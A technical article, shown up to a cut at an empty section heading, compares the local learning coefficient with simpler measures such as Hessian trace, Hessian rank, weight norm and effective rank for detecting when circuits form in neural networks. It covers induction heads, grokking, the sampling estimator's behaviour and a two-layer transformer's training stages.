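# Do simpler geometric measures detect circuit formation as well as the local learning coefficient?

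## Known circuits and what it means to detect their formation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. Most of the improvement is gradual, but sometimes a network acquires a new mechanism within a short stretch of training, such as a procedure for copying patterns or adding numbers. The loss curve may show little or no sign of this change, so the question is which measurement does, and whether it has to take a lot of compute.

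The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and describes how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Estimating it requires a sampling run around each set of weights examined. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC through the training of two small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and proposed it as a way to notice new mechanisms before understanding them. The simpler measures, which take less computation, are the total curvature of the loss, the overall size of the weights, the number of directions that a weight matrix uses substantially, and the loss curve itself.

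Comparing the LLC with simpler geometric measures requires circuits whose time of formation is already known. A circuit is a part of a trained network whose computation researchers have identified by reverse engineering. If they also kept checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, they can find out when the circuit appeared. For this they need a circuit marker, a measurement that shows when the circuit is present and is independent of the geometry of the loss. Two circuits have good markers and a large literature, and most of the evidence on the LLC concerns one or the other.

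### Induction heads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. A head compares a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. The better the match, the more attention the head gives that earlier position and the more of its content it copies forward.

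An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Captain Ahab" and, some paragraphs later, "Captain" again. The induction head raises the probability that "Ahab" comes next. It cannot do this alone, because an attention score depends only on the information at the two positions being compared, and the position of "Ahab" at first holds no information about the word before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token came just before it. The induction head can then match the current "Captain" to the position marked as preceded by "Captain", attend to "Ahab" there and copy it into the prediction. The same mechanism works for any two tokens. An ordinary transformer with a single attention layer does not form this circuit, because it has no earlier head to record the previous token.

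Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured the circuit in 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters. Their main marker is the prefix-matching score. One feeds the model a sequence of random tokens twice over and records how much attention a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

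$$\mathrm{PS}(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha_h\bigl(i,\;i-(n-1)\bigr),$$

where $n$ is the length of the random sequence (usually 50) and $\alpha_h(i,j)$ is the attention of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$. Random tokens matter here, since no knowledge of ordinary language helps with them. A companion measure, the copying score, checks whether the head also makes the attended token more likely as the output.

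The other marker, the in-context learning score, measures behaviour. It is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that uses context well predicts late tokens better than early ones, so the score is negative and falls further as the ability grows. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the gap between the two losses widened from less than 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there regardless of model size. High prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, as did a bump in the loss curve, the only place where the curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

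Induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time is only weak evidence that they are linked, so Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads contribute to the ability. They changed the architecture so that each key mixed in the preceding token's key, which gives a single head the information it otherwise lacks. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper ones acquired it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. For large models their evidence is mostly correlational, and Aoyama and colleagues point to later work by Yin and Steinhardt that credits a different set of heads with learning a task from a few examples. The prefix-matching score is therefore a safer marker of the circuit than the in-context learning score, which measures something the circuit helps produce.

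Even well-studied circuits are only partly understood. In a comment published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reported replacing each head's attention with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, this recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by deleting the head. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and a further rule for longer matches added 10%. The markers of circuit formation also change at slightly different times. Aoyama and colleagues found that the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs rises slightly later than the attention scores, because accuracy counts only the cases where the right token has become the most probable. Circuit formation therefore spans a window of training, whose start and end depend slightly on the marker used.

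### Modular addition and grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become near perfect. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of all pairs, with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The network soon fitted the training pairs perfectly but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), it began to answer the unseen pairs correctly.

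By reverse engineering the final network, Nanda and colleagues found that it does addition by rotation. The embedding, the matrix that turns each input into a vector, maps a number $a$ to $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The middle layers combine these by the school identity

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi)=\cos\theta\,\cos\varphi-\sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

and its counterpart for the sine, with $\theta=w_k a$ and $\varphi=w_k b$, which yields the cosine and sine of the angle for the sum $a+b$. The output layer then gives every possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. At the right answer every cosine equals 1 and the terms add up; at a wrong answer they disagree and largely cancel. In the main network only five frequencies did the work, $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$, and sums of this form explained 95% of the variance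 in the output scores. Deleting every other frequency from the outputs lowered the loss by 70%, so what remained outside the circuit was doing slight harm.

These deletions became the markers of the circuit's formation. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the components of the five key frequencies and a constant. It falls when the circuit alone can do the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers spread over the whole range of frequencies, so removing five of them barely raises the loss of a network that has memorised, but raises it considerably for a network that relies on the circuit.

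Up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together as the network memorised the training data. From 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose as the network came to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised, and the restricted loss began to fall. The training and test losses alone would not have revealed this change. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed the memorising components. The jump in accuracy therefore came from removing the memorised solution, after the new one was largely in place.

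Grokking therefore has two dates, thousands of epochs apart, and test accuracy shows only the later one. A measure that moves at epoch 10,000 detects a change that the test loss already shows. The Fourier markers are limited too, because researchers derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Nobody could have computed the restricted loss at epoch 2,000 without already knowing which five frequencies the trained network would use. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures are specific to one task, took a lot of manual work and cannot predict when the jump will come.

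### Why a moving curve proves little

Most quantities change during training, and many change fastest when the network does. In the grokking run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the circuit formed and steeply during the clean-up. This fall doesn't by itself show that the measure detects the circuit, because weight decay would somewhat shrink the weights of any network whose training loss is already near zero, with or without a circuit.

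*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that in all five training runs of a small language model, the average length of correctly spelled words, the number of distinct misspelled ones and several statistics of their distribution shifted within the same range of epochs, while the loss stayed smooth. The paper reasonably takes this agreement as a sign that the transition is real. But since even a count of misspelled words shifts at the right time, good timing is weak evidence for choosing one detector over another.

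Curves also bend for reasons unrelated to circuits. Olsson and colleagues reduced the weight decay of their small models at about 5 billion tokens, after the phase change was over, and one of their induction measures, computed from the weights, has a visible kink at that point.

A subtler mistake is to use the measure being tested to define the event it is supposed to detect. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the estimated LLC curve is flat, then searched for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage. They found such changes in most stages but reported none in the last stage of either model, so the search could fail. Still, so much changes over a long stretch of training that a researcher with enough metrics will find a change in almost any interval. The match therefore supports the LLC only to the extent that boundaries drawn another way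 would have matched less well. It is cleaner to date the circuit by its markers first, and then examine how the LLC and competing measures changed around that time.

### Five tests

The comparison of the LLC with cheaper measures comes down to timing, specificity, location, repeatability and cost.

*Timing* is whether the measure changes when the markers do. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, shows that two signals of grokking can be far apart. In his networks for modular arithmetic, the effective rank of the embedding (roughly, how many directions the matrix uses) settled 10,000 or more steps after test accuracy had risen, while a measure of Fourier structure that he cites from Sivasankar reached its final level about 1,700 steps before. Lead time should be judged alongside false alarms, because a detector can warn earlier just by being more sensitive. *Distributional Spectral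 Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports both for its detector and shows that lower thresholds bring earlier warnings but more false ones.

A detector has *specificity* if it gives no signal when no circuit forms. Testing this requires runs in which the network learns something, but not the circuit. For induction heads, one can use one-layer transformers or the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which never formed these heads. For arithmetic, one can train on random labels, which follow no rule, as Verma (2026) did in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* to check his attention statistics. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* found through such controls that its signal also reached high values in runs that never grokked, and it replaced a fixed threshold with a sustained rise relative to the run itself.

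*Location* means that the measure identifies which part of the network changed. The prefix-matching score does this because each head has its own score. A single LLC or weight norm for the whole network does not. One can restrict the LLC to chosen weights, but one can also compute a norm or a curvature for a single head, so a fair comparison that restricts the LLC should also restrict the simpler measures.

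*Repeatability* is agreement across random seeds, which set a network's initial weights and often the order of its data. The time of grokking varies between seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reran ten set-ups with five seeds each and found a typical spread of 8% of the mean, rising to 18% near the settings where grokking fails altogether. In the 12,000-parameter model of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), rounding differences from the order of addition determined whether the network generalised at all for a sixth of the seeds, and effects that looked dramatic in single runs disappeared when conditions were compared seed by seed. A detector should therefore follow the markers within each run, and matching average curves are not enough to show that it does. The classic work on induction heads used one training run per model, so it provides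 little evidence of repeatability, though Aoyama and colleagues later repeated six of their set-ups with three seeds and found that the runs agreed closely on when the heads formed.

That leaves *cost*. The loss curve is free. Verma's attention statistics lengthened training by about 3%, whereas his LLC estimates took three sampling chains of 200 draws at every checkpoint. For induction heads there is an even cheaper competitor. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of training tokens at which the heads emerge, $N$, to the batch size $B$ (how many sequences the model processes per update) and the context length $C$:

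$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986 in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The formula requires no measurements of the network, so a detector that only dates the formation of a known circuit adds little. But someone first had to discover induction heads and devise a score for them, and the LLC, if it works as proposed, would make that work unnecessary.

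## What the learning coefficient and the simpler measures compute

The weight norm and the effective rank depend only on the weights. The Hessian trace and the Hessian rank depend on the second derivatives of the loss at one point. The LLC depends on the shape of the loss around that point, in the limit as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks to zero. Researchers cannot take this limit for a trained transformer, so they plot an estimate from random sampling. With some of the settings they have used, this estimate can behave much more like the Hessian trace than the LLC itself does.

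### The volume law

Suppose the weights $w^*$ lie at a local minimum of the loss $L$. Draw a small ball around them that contains no weights with a lower loss, and choose a tolerance $\epsilon$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, found how this volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero:

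$$V(\epsilon)\sim c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the law to the surroundings of a single minimum and named the exponent $\lambda$ the LLC. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, matter less because the power of $\epsilon$ dominates when $\epsilon$ is small. If $m=1$, halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. At a minimum with a low LLC, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights do almost as well. This property is called degeneracy.

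In an ordinary bowl with $d$ weights, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The width of the low-loss region shrinks like $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in each direction and its volume like $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so the LLC is $d/2$ and each direction contributes 1/2. A direction contributes nothing if the loss is constant along it, and 1/4 if the loss rises with the fourth power, since the width then shrinks only like $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Hoogland and colleagues therefore liken the LLC to an effective parameter count. They also warn against picturing it as the breadth of a basin, because a steeper quadratic bowl has a different constant $c$ but the same exponent.

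### The Hessian measures and the two measures of the weights

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij}=\partial^2 L/\partial w_i\,\partial w_j$. Its eigenvalues $h_1,\dots,h_d$ are the curvatures of the loss along $d$ perpendicular directions, and

$$\mathrm{Tr}\,H=\sum_i h_i,\qquad \mathrm{rank}\,H=\text{the number of } i \text{ with } h_i\neq 0.$$

On a computer almost no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so in practice one counts the eigenvalues above a threshold, and somebody has to choose the threshold. The weight norm and the effective rank of a weight matrix $M$ are

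$$\|w\|=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{erank}(M)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr),\quad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $M$, the factors by which it stretches its input along its principal directions. If $k$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. A matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.4, because the larger value makes up most of their sum. Some authors square the singular values first, which gives a lower count when they are unequal.

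A network with three million weights has a Hessian with nine trillion entries, so nobody writes it out. Hutchinson's estimator obtains the trace without doing so, and Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, set out how. One draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$, so that the average of $vv^\top$ is the identity matrix. Then

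$$\mathbb{E}[v^\top H v]=\mathrm{Tr}\bigl(H\,\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\bigr)=\mathrm{Tr}\,H.$$

The product $Hv$ is the gradient of the number $\nabla L(w)^\top v$ (with $v$ held fixed), so ordinary automatic differentiation can compute it. Averaging $v^\top Hv$ over $k$ random vectors estimates the trace of $H$. If no eigenvalue is negative, the standard error is at most $\sqrt{2/k}$ times the trace. For the 100 vectors that Cullen and colleagues use, this bound is 14% of the trace, and the error is much smaller when many directions share the curvature. Hessian rank is harder to estimate because it depends on telling small eigenvalues from zero, and the attempt to estimate it for the two-layer language model in the next section failed.

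### Losses with two weights

The table shows how far these measures can disagree, using five losses with two weights, $x$ and $y$. Each loss has a minimum at the origin, where the measures are computed.

| Loss | Hessian trace | Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $x^2+y^4$ | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| $100x^2+y^4$ | 200 | 1 | 3/4 |
| $x^2y^2$ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x^2y^4$ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

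Adding $y^4$ to the loss $x^2$ raises the LLC by 1/4 but doesn't change the Hessian at the minimum. Multiplying the $x^2$ term by 100 then raises the Hessian trace a hundredfold without changing the LLC. So either quantity can change while the other stays the same.

For $x^2y^2$ every second derivative at the origin is zero, yet the loss is not flat there. The weights with zero loss form a cross, made of the two axes. Within the square where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are at most 1, the region with loss below $\epsilon$ has area

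$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\Bigl(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\Bigr),$$

which is the volume law with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. At another point of the cross, $(0,y_0)$, the trace is $2y_0^2$ and the LLC is still 1/2. The trace can therefore take any non-negative value along a valley of equally good weights. For $x^2y^4$ the Hessian is also zero at the origin, though the LLC is only half as large; Hoogland and colleagues use this loss to show that no measure derived from the Hessian can tell such degeneracies apart.

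Hessian rank does constrain the LLC. At a minimum where the Hessian has rank $r$, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of $r$ squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other $d-r$ coordinates (mathematicians call this the splitting lemma). The squares contribute $r/2$ to the LLC, and the remainder contributes nothing if it is zero throughout and a positive amount otherwise. Half the Hessian rank is therefore a lower bound. There is also an upper bound. The remainder has no quadratic part, and at a minimum it cannot have a cubic part either, so it rises no faster than a fourth power and contributes at most 1/4 per coordinate:

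$$\frac r2\;\le\;\lambda\;\le\;\frac r2+\frac{d-r}{4}.$$

The LLC equals the lower bound for the loss $x^2$ and the upper bound for $x^2+y^4$. If the loss has no curvature along most of a network's weights, the bounds are far apart, and the LLC can change a lot while the rank stays the same.

These statements hold exactly at a minimum, but checkpoints are rarely exactly at one. For the loss $x^2+y^4$ at $y=0.1$, the second derivative in $y$ is 0.12, so the Hessian rank is 2 with a threshold of 0.01 and 1 with a threshold of 1. The LLC at the nearby minimum is 3/4 regardless of the threshold.

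### Rescaling the weights

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If you multiply all the weights and the bias leading into such a unit by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10, the network still computes the same function. A measure that is affected by this rescaling can therefore change even when the network's behavior does not.

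The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by $xy$ and should learn to multiply by 1, with loss $(xy-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $y=1/x$ is a perfect solution, and the Hessian rank is 1 and the LLC 1/2 everywhere on it. Weight decay would slowly move the network along the curve from $(10,\,0.1)$ towards $(1,1)$. The Hessian trace would fall from 200 towards 4 and the weight norm from 10 towards 1.4, while the function hardly changed. In a larger network, a similar fall could be mistaken for a sign that a circuit had formed.

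Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change its effective rank, but rescaling a single unit does. A matrix with two perpendicular rows of equal length has effective rank 2. Making one row ten times as long, and compensating in the next layer, lowers the effective rank to 1.4.

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC is invariant under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change scales small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter $c$ in the volume law but not the exponent. This argument holds only as the tolerance goes to zero, since the volume at any fixed tolerance does change. The Hessian rank at an exact minimum is also invariant, but the number of eigenvalues above a threshold is not.

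### The estimator, step by step

Computing an LLC exactly requires a difficult procedure from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities. Lau and colleagues instead estimate it by letting the weights wander at random near the checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises. The wandering follows stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary training with two additions, a pull back towards the checkpoint $w^*$ and random noise:

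$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl[n\beta\,\nabla L(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Bigr]+\text{noise of variance }\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $n$ the number of training examples. The inverse temperature $\beta$ appears only in the product $n\beta$, which determines how strongly the loss constrains the weights. The localisation strength $\gamma$ determines the strength of the term that pulls the weights toward the checkpoint. Each step uses the gradient on a small batch, not the whole dataset.

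One starts several such chains at the checkpoint and discards the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing. After enough steps, the chains visit weights with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-n\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr).$$

The estimated LLC is the average rise in the loss, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\bigr).$$

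The volume law explains why this works. If we ignore the pull and take $m=1$, the volume of weights with excess loss near $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$, and the sampler visits each of them with relative frequency $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. The sampled excess loss therefore has density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$ and mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. The sampler thus works at a finite tolerance of about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, whereas the definition takes the tolerance to zero.

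The weight-refined LLC varies only the chosen weights. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen dataset. The trace can be restricted in both ways too.

### The estimate on a quadratic loss

For a purely quadratic loss one can calculate the estimate exactly from these definitions. Let $u_i$ be the displacement from the checkpoint along the $i$-th eigenvector of the Hessian, so that $L=L(w^*)+\frac12\sum_i h_iu_i^2$. The sampling density is then a product of Gaussians, with variance $1/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$ in direction $i$. The average rise in the loss is $\frac12\sum_i h_i/(n\beta h_i+\gamma)$, and therefore

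$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i+\gamma}.$$

The contribution of a direction depends on how its curvature compares with $\gamma/(n\beta)$. Far above this value the direction contributes almost 1/2, whatever its exact curvature. Far below it, the contribution is proportional to the curvature. If $\gamma$ is so small that all non-zero curvatures are far above the value, the estimate is half the Hessian rank. If $\gamma$ is so large that all are far below it, the estimate becomes

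$$\hat\lambda\approx\frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H,$$

the Hessian trace times a constant. Lau and colleagues mention a related fact, that Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\frac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$. A strong pull turns the sampler into such a source of noise, with $\sigma^2=1/\gamma$.

Suppose three directions have curvatures 1000, 10 and 0.1, with $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$. The three fractions are then 100/101, 1/2 and 1/101, and the estimate is 0.75, whereas half the rank is 1.5. Doubling the largest curvature raises the estimate by only 0.002 but nearly doubles the trace, from 1010 to 2010. Doubling the middle curvature raises the estimate to 0.83 and the trace by 1%. The estimated LLC can therefore detect changes at moderate curvature that barely affect the trace when a few very steep directions dominate it. This may well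 be useful for detecting circuits, but it has nothing to do with singularities. Inserting the Hessian's eigenvalues into the formula would give the same benefit, so a fair comparison would include that soft count of eigenvalues alongside the trace.

How close a published estimate is to either extreme depends on the settings, which vary widely. Chain length matters as well as $\gamma$. A chain of $T$ steps is too short to spread out fully in a nearly flat direction, and solving the update rule for its variance shows that stopping early has about the same effect as a pull of strength $1/(\eta T)$. The cut-off in the table below is the larger of $\gamma$ and $1/(\eta T)$, divided by $n\beta$. Directions with curvature well above the cut-off count almost fully. The table covers networks already introduced, the deep linear networks on which Lau and colleagues tested their method, and the transformers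 in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025).

| Experiment | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $1/(\eta T)$ | Cut-off curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, largest linear networks | 72,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | 22 | 100 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | 67 | 67 | 0.7 | 1 |
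| *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | 30 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Cullen and colleagues, quadratic network | 30 | 5 | 14 | 0.5 |

Each cut-off is meaningful only relative to the eigenvalues of the same network, because eigenvalues depend on the scale of the loss and the weights. But the language model's cut-off, about 5, is notable even so. Its estimated LLC is largely a rescaled trace unless much of its curvature lies in directions with eigenvalues above that cut-off.

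A strong pull can also remove the sensitivity to higher-order structure that distinguishes the LLC from half the rank of the Hessian. For a single weight with loss $y^4$, the LLC is 1/4 and the Hessian is zero. At $n\beta=30$, the estimate is 0.25 when $\gamma$ is close to zero, about 0.19 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.001 at $\gamma=300$. With the settings for the language model it is 0.006, so a direction like this one would look flat, as it does in the Hessian. These estimates can therefore miss a good deal of higher-order structure, though they would still detect a much steeper quartic.

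The formula also implies that the estimate, unlike the LLC, changes when the weights are rescaled, because the pull $\gamma$ acts equally on all weights regardless of their scale. For the loss $(xy-1)^2$ with $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, the estimate is 0.14 at $(1,1)$ and 0.48 at $(10,\,0.1)$, though the LLC is 1/2 at both.

When Lau and colleagues rescaled two neighbouring layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, the estimate did not change, but they had adjusted the sampler's step size for each layer by hand to match the factor applied. In ordinary training nobody knows what factor to correct for, and they say that one would have to learn the adjustment from the samples. Some later work, such as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), adapts the step sizes automatically. This helps the chains to explore,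 but if the pull stays the same in every direction, the density they are meant to sample still depends on the units.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Extending the quadratic calculation shows what then happens. Suppose the loss slopes with gradient $g$ in a direction without curvature. The chains drift downhill, and the direction contributes

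$$-\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}$$

to the estimate. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, a slope of 0.1 contributes $-0.03$ and a slope of 1 contributes $-3$. The estimated LLC can thus rise merely because the gradient has become smaller. It can even be negative, which a true LLC never is, and Lau and colleagues list negative estimates among the common failures.

Downward curvature causes a different problem. If $h_i$ is negative and $n\beta|h_i|$ exceeds $\gamma$, the pull is too weak to hold the chain in that direction, and the chain moves to a region of lower loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, saw chains escape this way from high-loss critical points when the step size was badly chosen. They lowered the step size for those points and discarded any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below its starting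 loss. At low-loss critical points, their estimates were close to the theoretical values.

Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training as long as $\gamma$ is large enough, but regard the reason as an open problem. The quadratic calculation suggests part of the reason, which is that a larger $\gamma$ holds the chains in place against stronger downward curvature. A larger $\gamma$ also moves the estimate towards the trace, so the settings that make the estimator usable in mid-training are also those where it provides the least information beyond the Hessian.

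The trace can understate curvature away from a minimum, because positive and negative curvature cancel. Cullen and colleagues give the example of $x^2-y^2$, which has a trace of zero but is not flat.

### Tests against known values

Checking the estimator requires networks whose LLC is known exactly, and there are few. Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with nothing in between, because Miki Aoyagi had derived a formula for their learning coefficients. They randomly generated more than 500 such networks, with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely over the whole range, even when the researchers first had to find a minimum by training. In a small ReLU network, results from the sampler also matched those from a slower, more exact one that uses the whole dataset at every step.

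This is good evidence that the method works near a minimum with a weak pull and long chains, but weaker evidence that it works for transformers in mid-training. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler separately for each size of network and kept only the last tenth of each chain. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, but they estimated the LLC of one solution drawn at random, which may be higher. They also did not compare the estimates with half the Hessian rank. Half the rank is already the correct answer in a linear network with generic weights, because the minima form a smooth surface from which the loss rises quadratically. The test could have distinguished the two measures only in networks where they had randomly lowered the rank of some matrices.

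Lau and colleagues replaced the ball in the definition with the pull $\gamma$. They conjecture but do not prove that this leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. The theory also assumes that the loss is the negative log-likelihood of independent observations. A transformer's loss instead averages over overlapping stretches of the same text, but Hoogland and colleagues found in their regression model that the checkpoints ranked in the same order when they used a proper likelihood.

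Later work has extended these tests only slightly beyond linear networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks as a benchmark for comparing samplers, because exact values are still unavailable for most other models. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for networks with one layer of squaring units. No true value is available for the image classifier that Lau and colleagues studied, and they advise comparing estimates only between similar models measured with the same settings.

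### Settings and cost

Running the sampler requires choosing the batch size, $n\beta$, $\gamma$, the step size, the number and length of the chains, and how many early steps to discard. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that in theory $\beta$ should be $1/\log n$ or a constant multiple of it. With a large dataset, this makes $n\beta$ so large that the sampler has to take tiny steps. Hoogland and colleagues therefore replaced $n$ with the batch size, which lowered $n\beta$ to 22 for the language model.

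Lau and colleagues find that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the chains do not settle and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chains diverge. They recommend monitoring a standard measure of numerical error and keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, because a stronger pull can outweigh the gradient of the loss. The language model uses $\gamma=100$, well above this range.

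Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues ran a grid of settings on the final checkpoint of the regression model and then checked the chosen ones on some earlier checkpoints. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint. This made the curves smoother and didn't change their overall shape, but the smoothness isn't evidence that each estimate is precise. Cullen and colleagues keep the settings fixed across all runs and interpret only relative values. This is sensible, but a change in the estimate can still come from slopes, curvature or units as well as from a change in the LLC.

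This sampling takes a lot of compute for such small networks. Estimating the LLC over one training run of the regression transformer, which has about 50,000 weights, took Hoogland and colleagues up to 72 CPU-hours. For the language model, which has about three million weights, it took around 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Repeat runs with fewer chains took about two hours each on a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* reports about one TPU-hour per run. These figures depend on how many checkpoints are examined and exclude the search for good settings.

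Hoogland and colleagues argue that LLC estimation scales better than computing the full Hessian, because its compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while the Hessian's grows with the square of that number. Estimating the trace scales as well as estimating the LLC, since Hutchinson's method never forms the full matrix and its compute also grows in proportion to the number of weights. With the settings of Cullen and colleagues, the LLC estimate takes three chains of 700 steps, or 2,100 gradients per checkpoint. Their trace estimate takes 100 products $Hv$, each requiring roughly as much compute as two gradients. On batches of equal size, the trace therefore takes about a tenth as much compute. If one computes the products over their whole training set of about 1,100 examples while the sampler uses batches of 128, the two estimates take about the same amount. The trace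 is also much easier to set up, because one chooses only the number of random vectors and the amount of data, and increasing either makes the estimate more accurate.

Computing the weight norm or the effective rank requires no data. The weight norm takes one pass over the weights, and the effective rank takes a singular value decomposition of each matrix, which is quick at this scale.

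## Induction heads in a two-layer language model

Researchers have estimated the LLC, the Hessian trace and the Hessian rank throughout the training of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model. Attention scores provide independent evidence of when the model's induction circuit formed.

### The model and its five stages

The model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and about 3.4 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues left out the MLP layers, which process each position separately in ordinary transformers, so that they could compare the model with the attention-only models of Olsson and colleagues. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code, and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They used no learning-rate schedule, so schedule changes cannot explain any bends in the curves.

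The points where the estimated LLC curve is flat divide the run into five stages:

| Steps | Estimated LLC | What the model acquires |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | rises | bigrams (which token tends to follow which) |
| 900–6,500 | rises | common n-grams (sequences of *n* tokens) and the use of token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | falls | previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | rises | induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | roughly level | no significant change found |

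Around step 900, the model's predictions come closest to the frequencies of token pairs in the training text, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Before then, deleting the model's information about token positions barely changes the loss. Afterwards, deleting it raises the loss, and the model becomes much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the small vocabulary (5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's) makes the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because each pair of tokens is more frequent.

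### Drawing the boundaries

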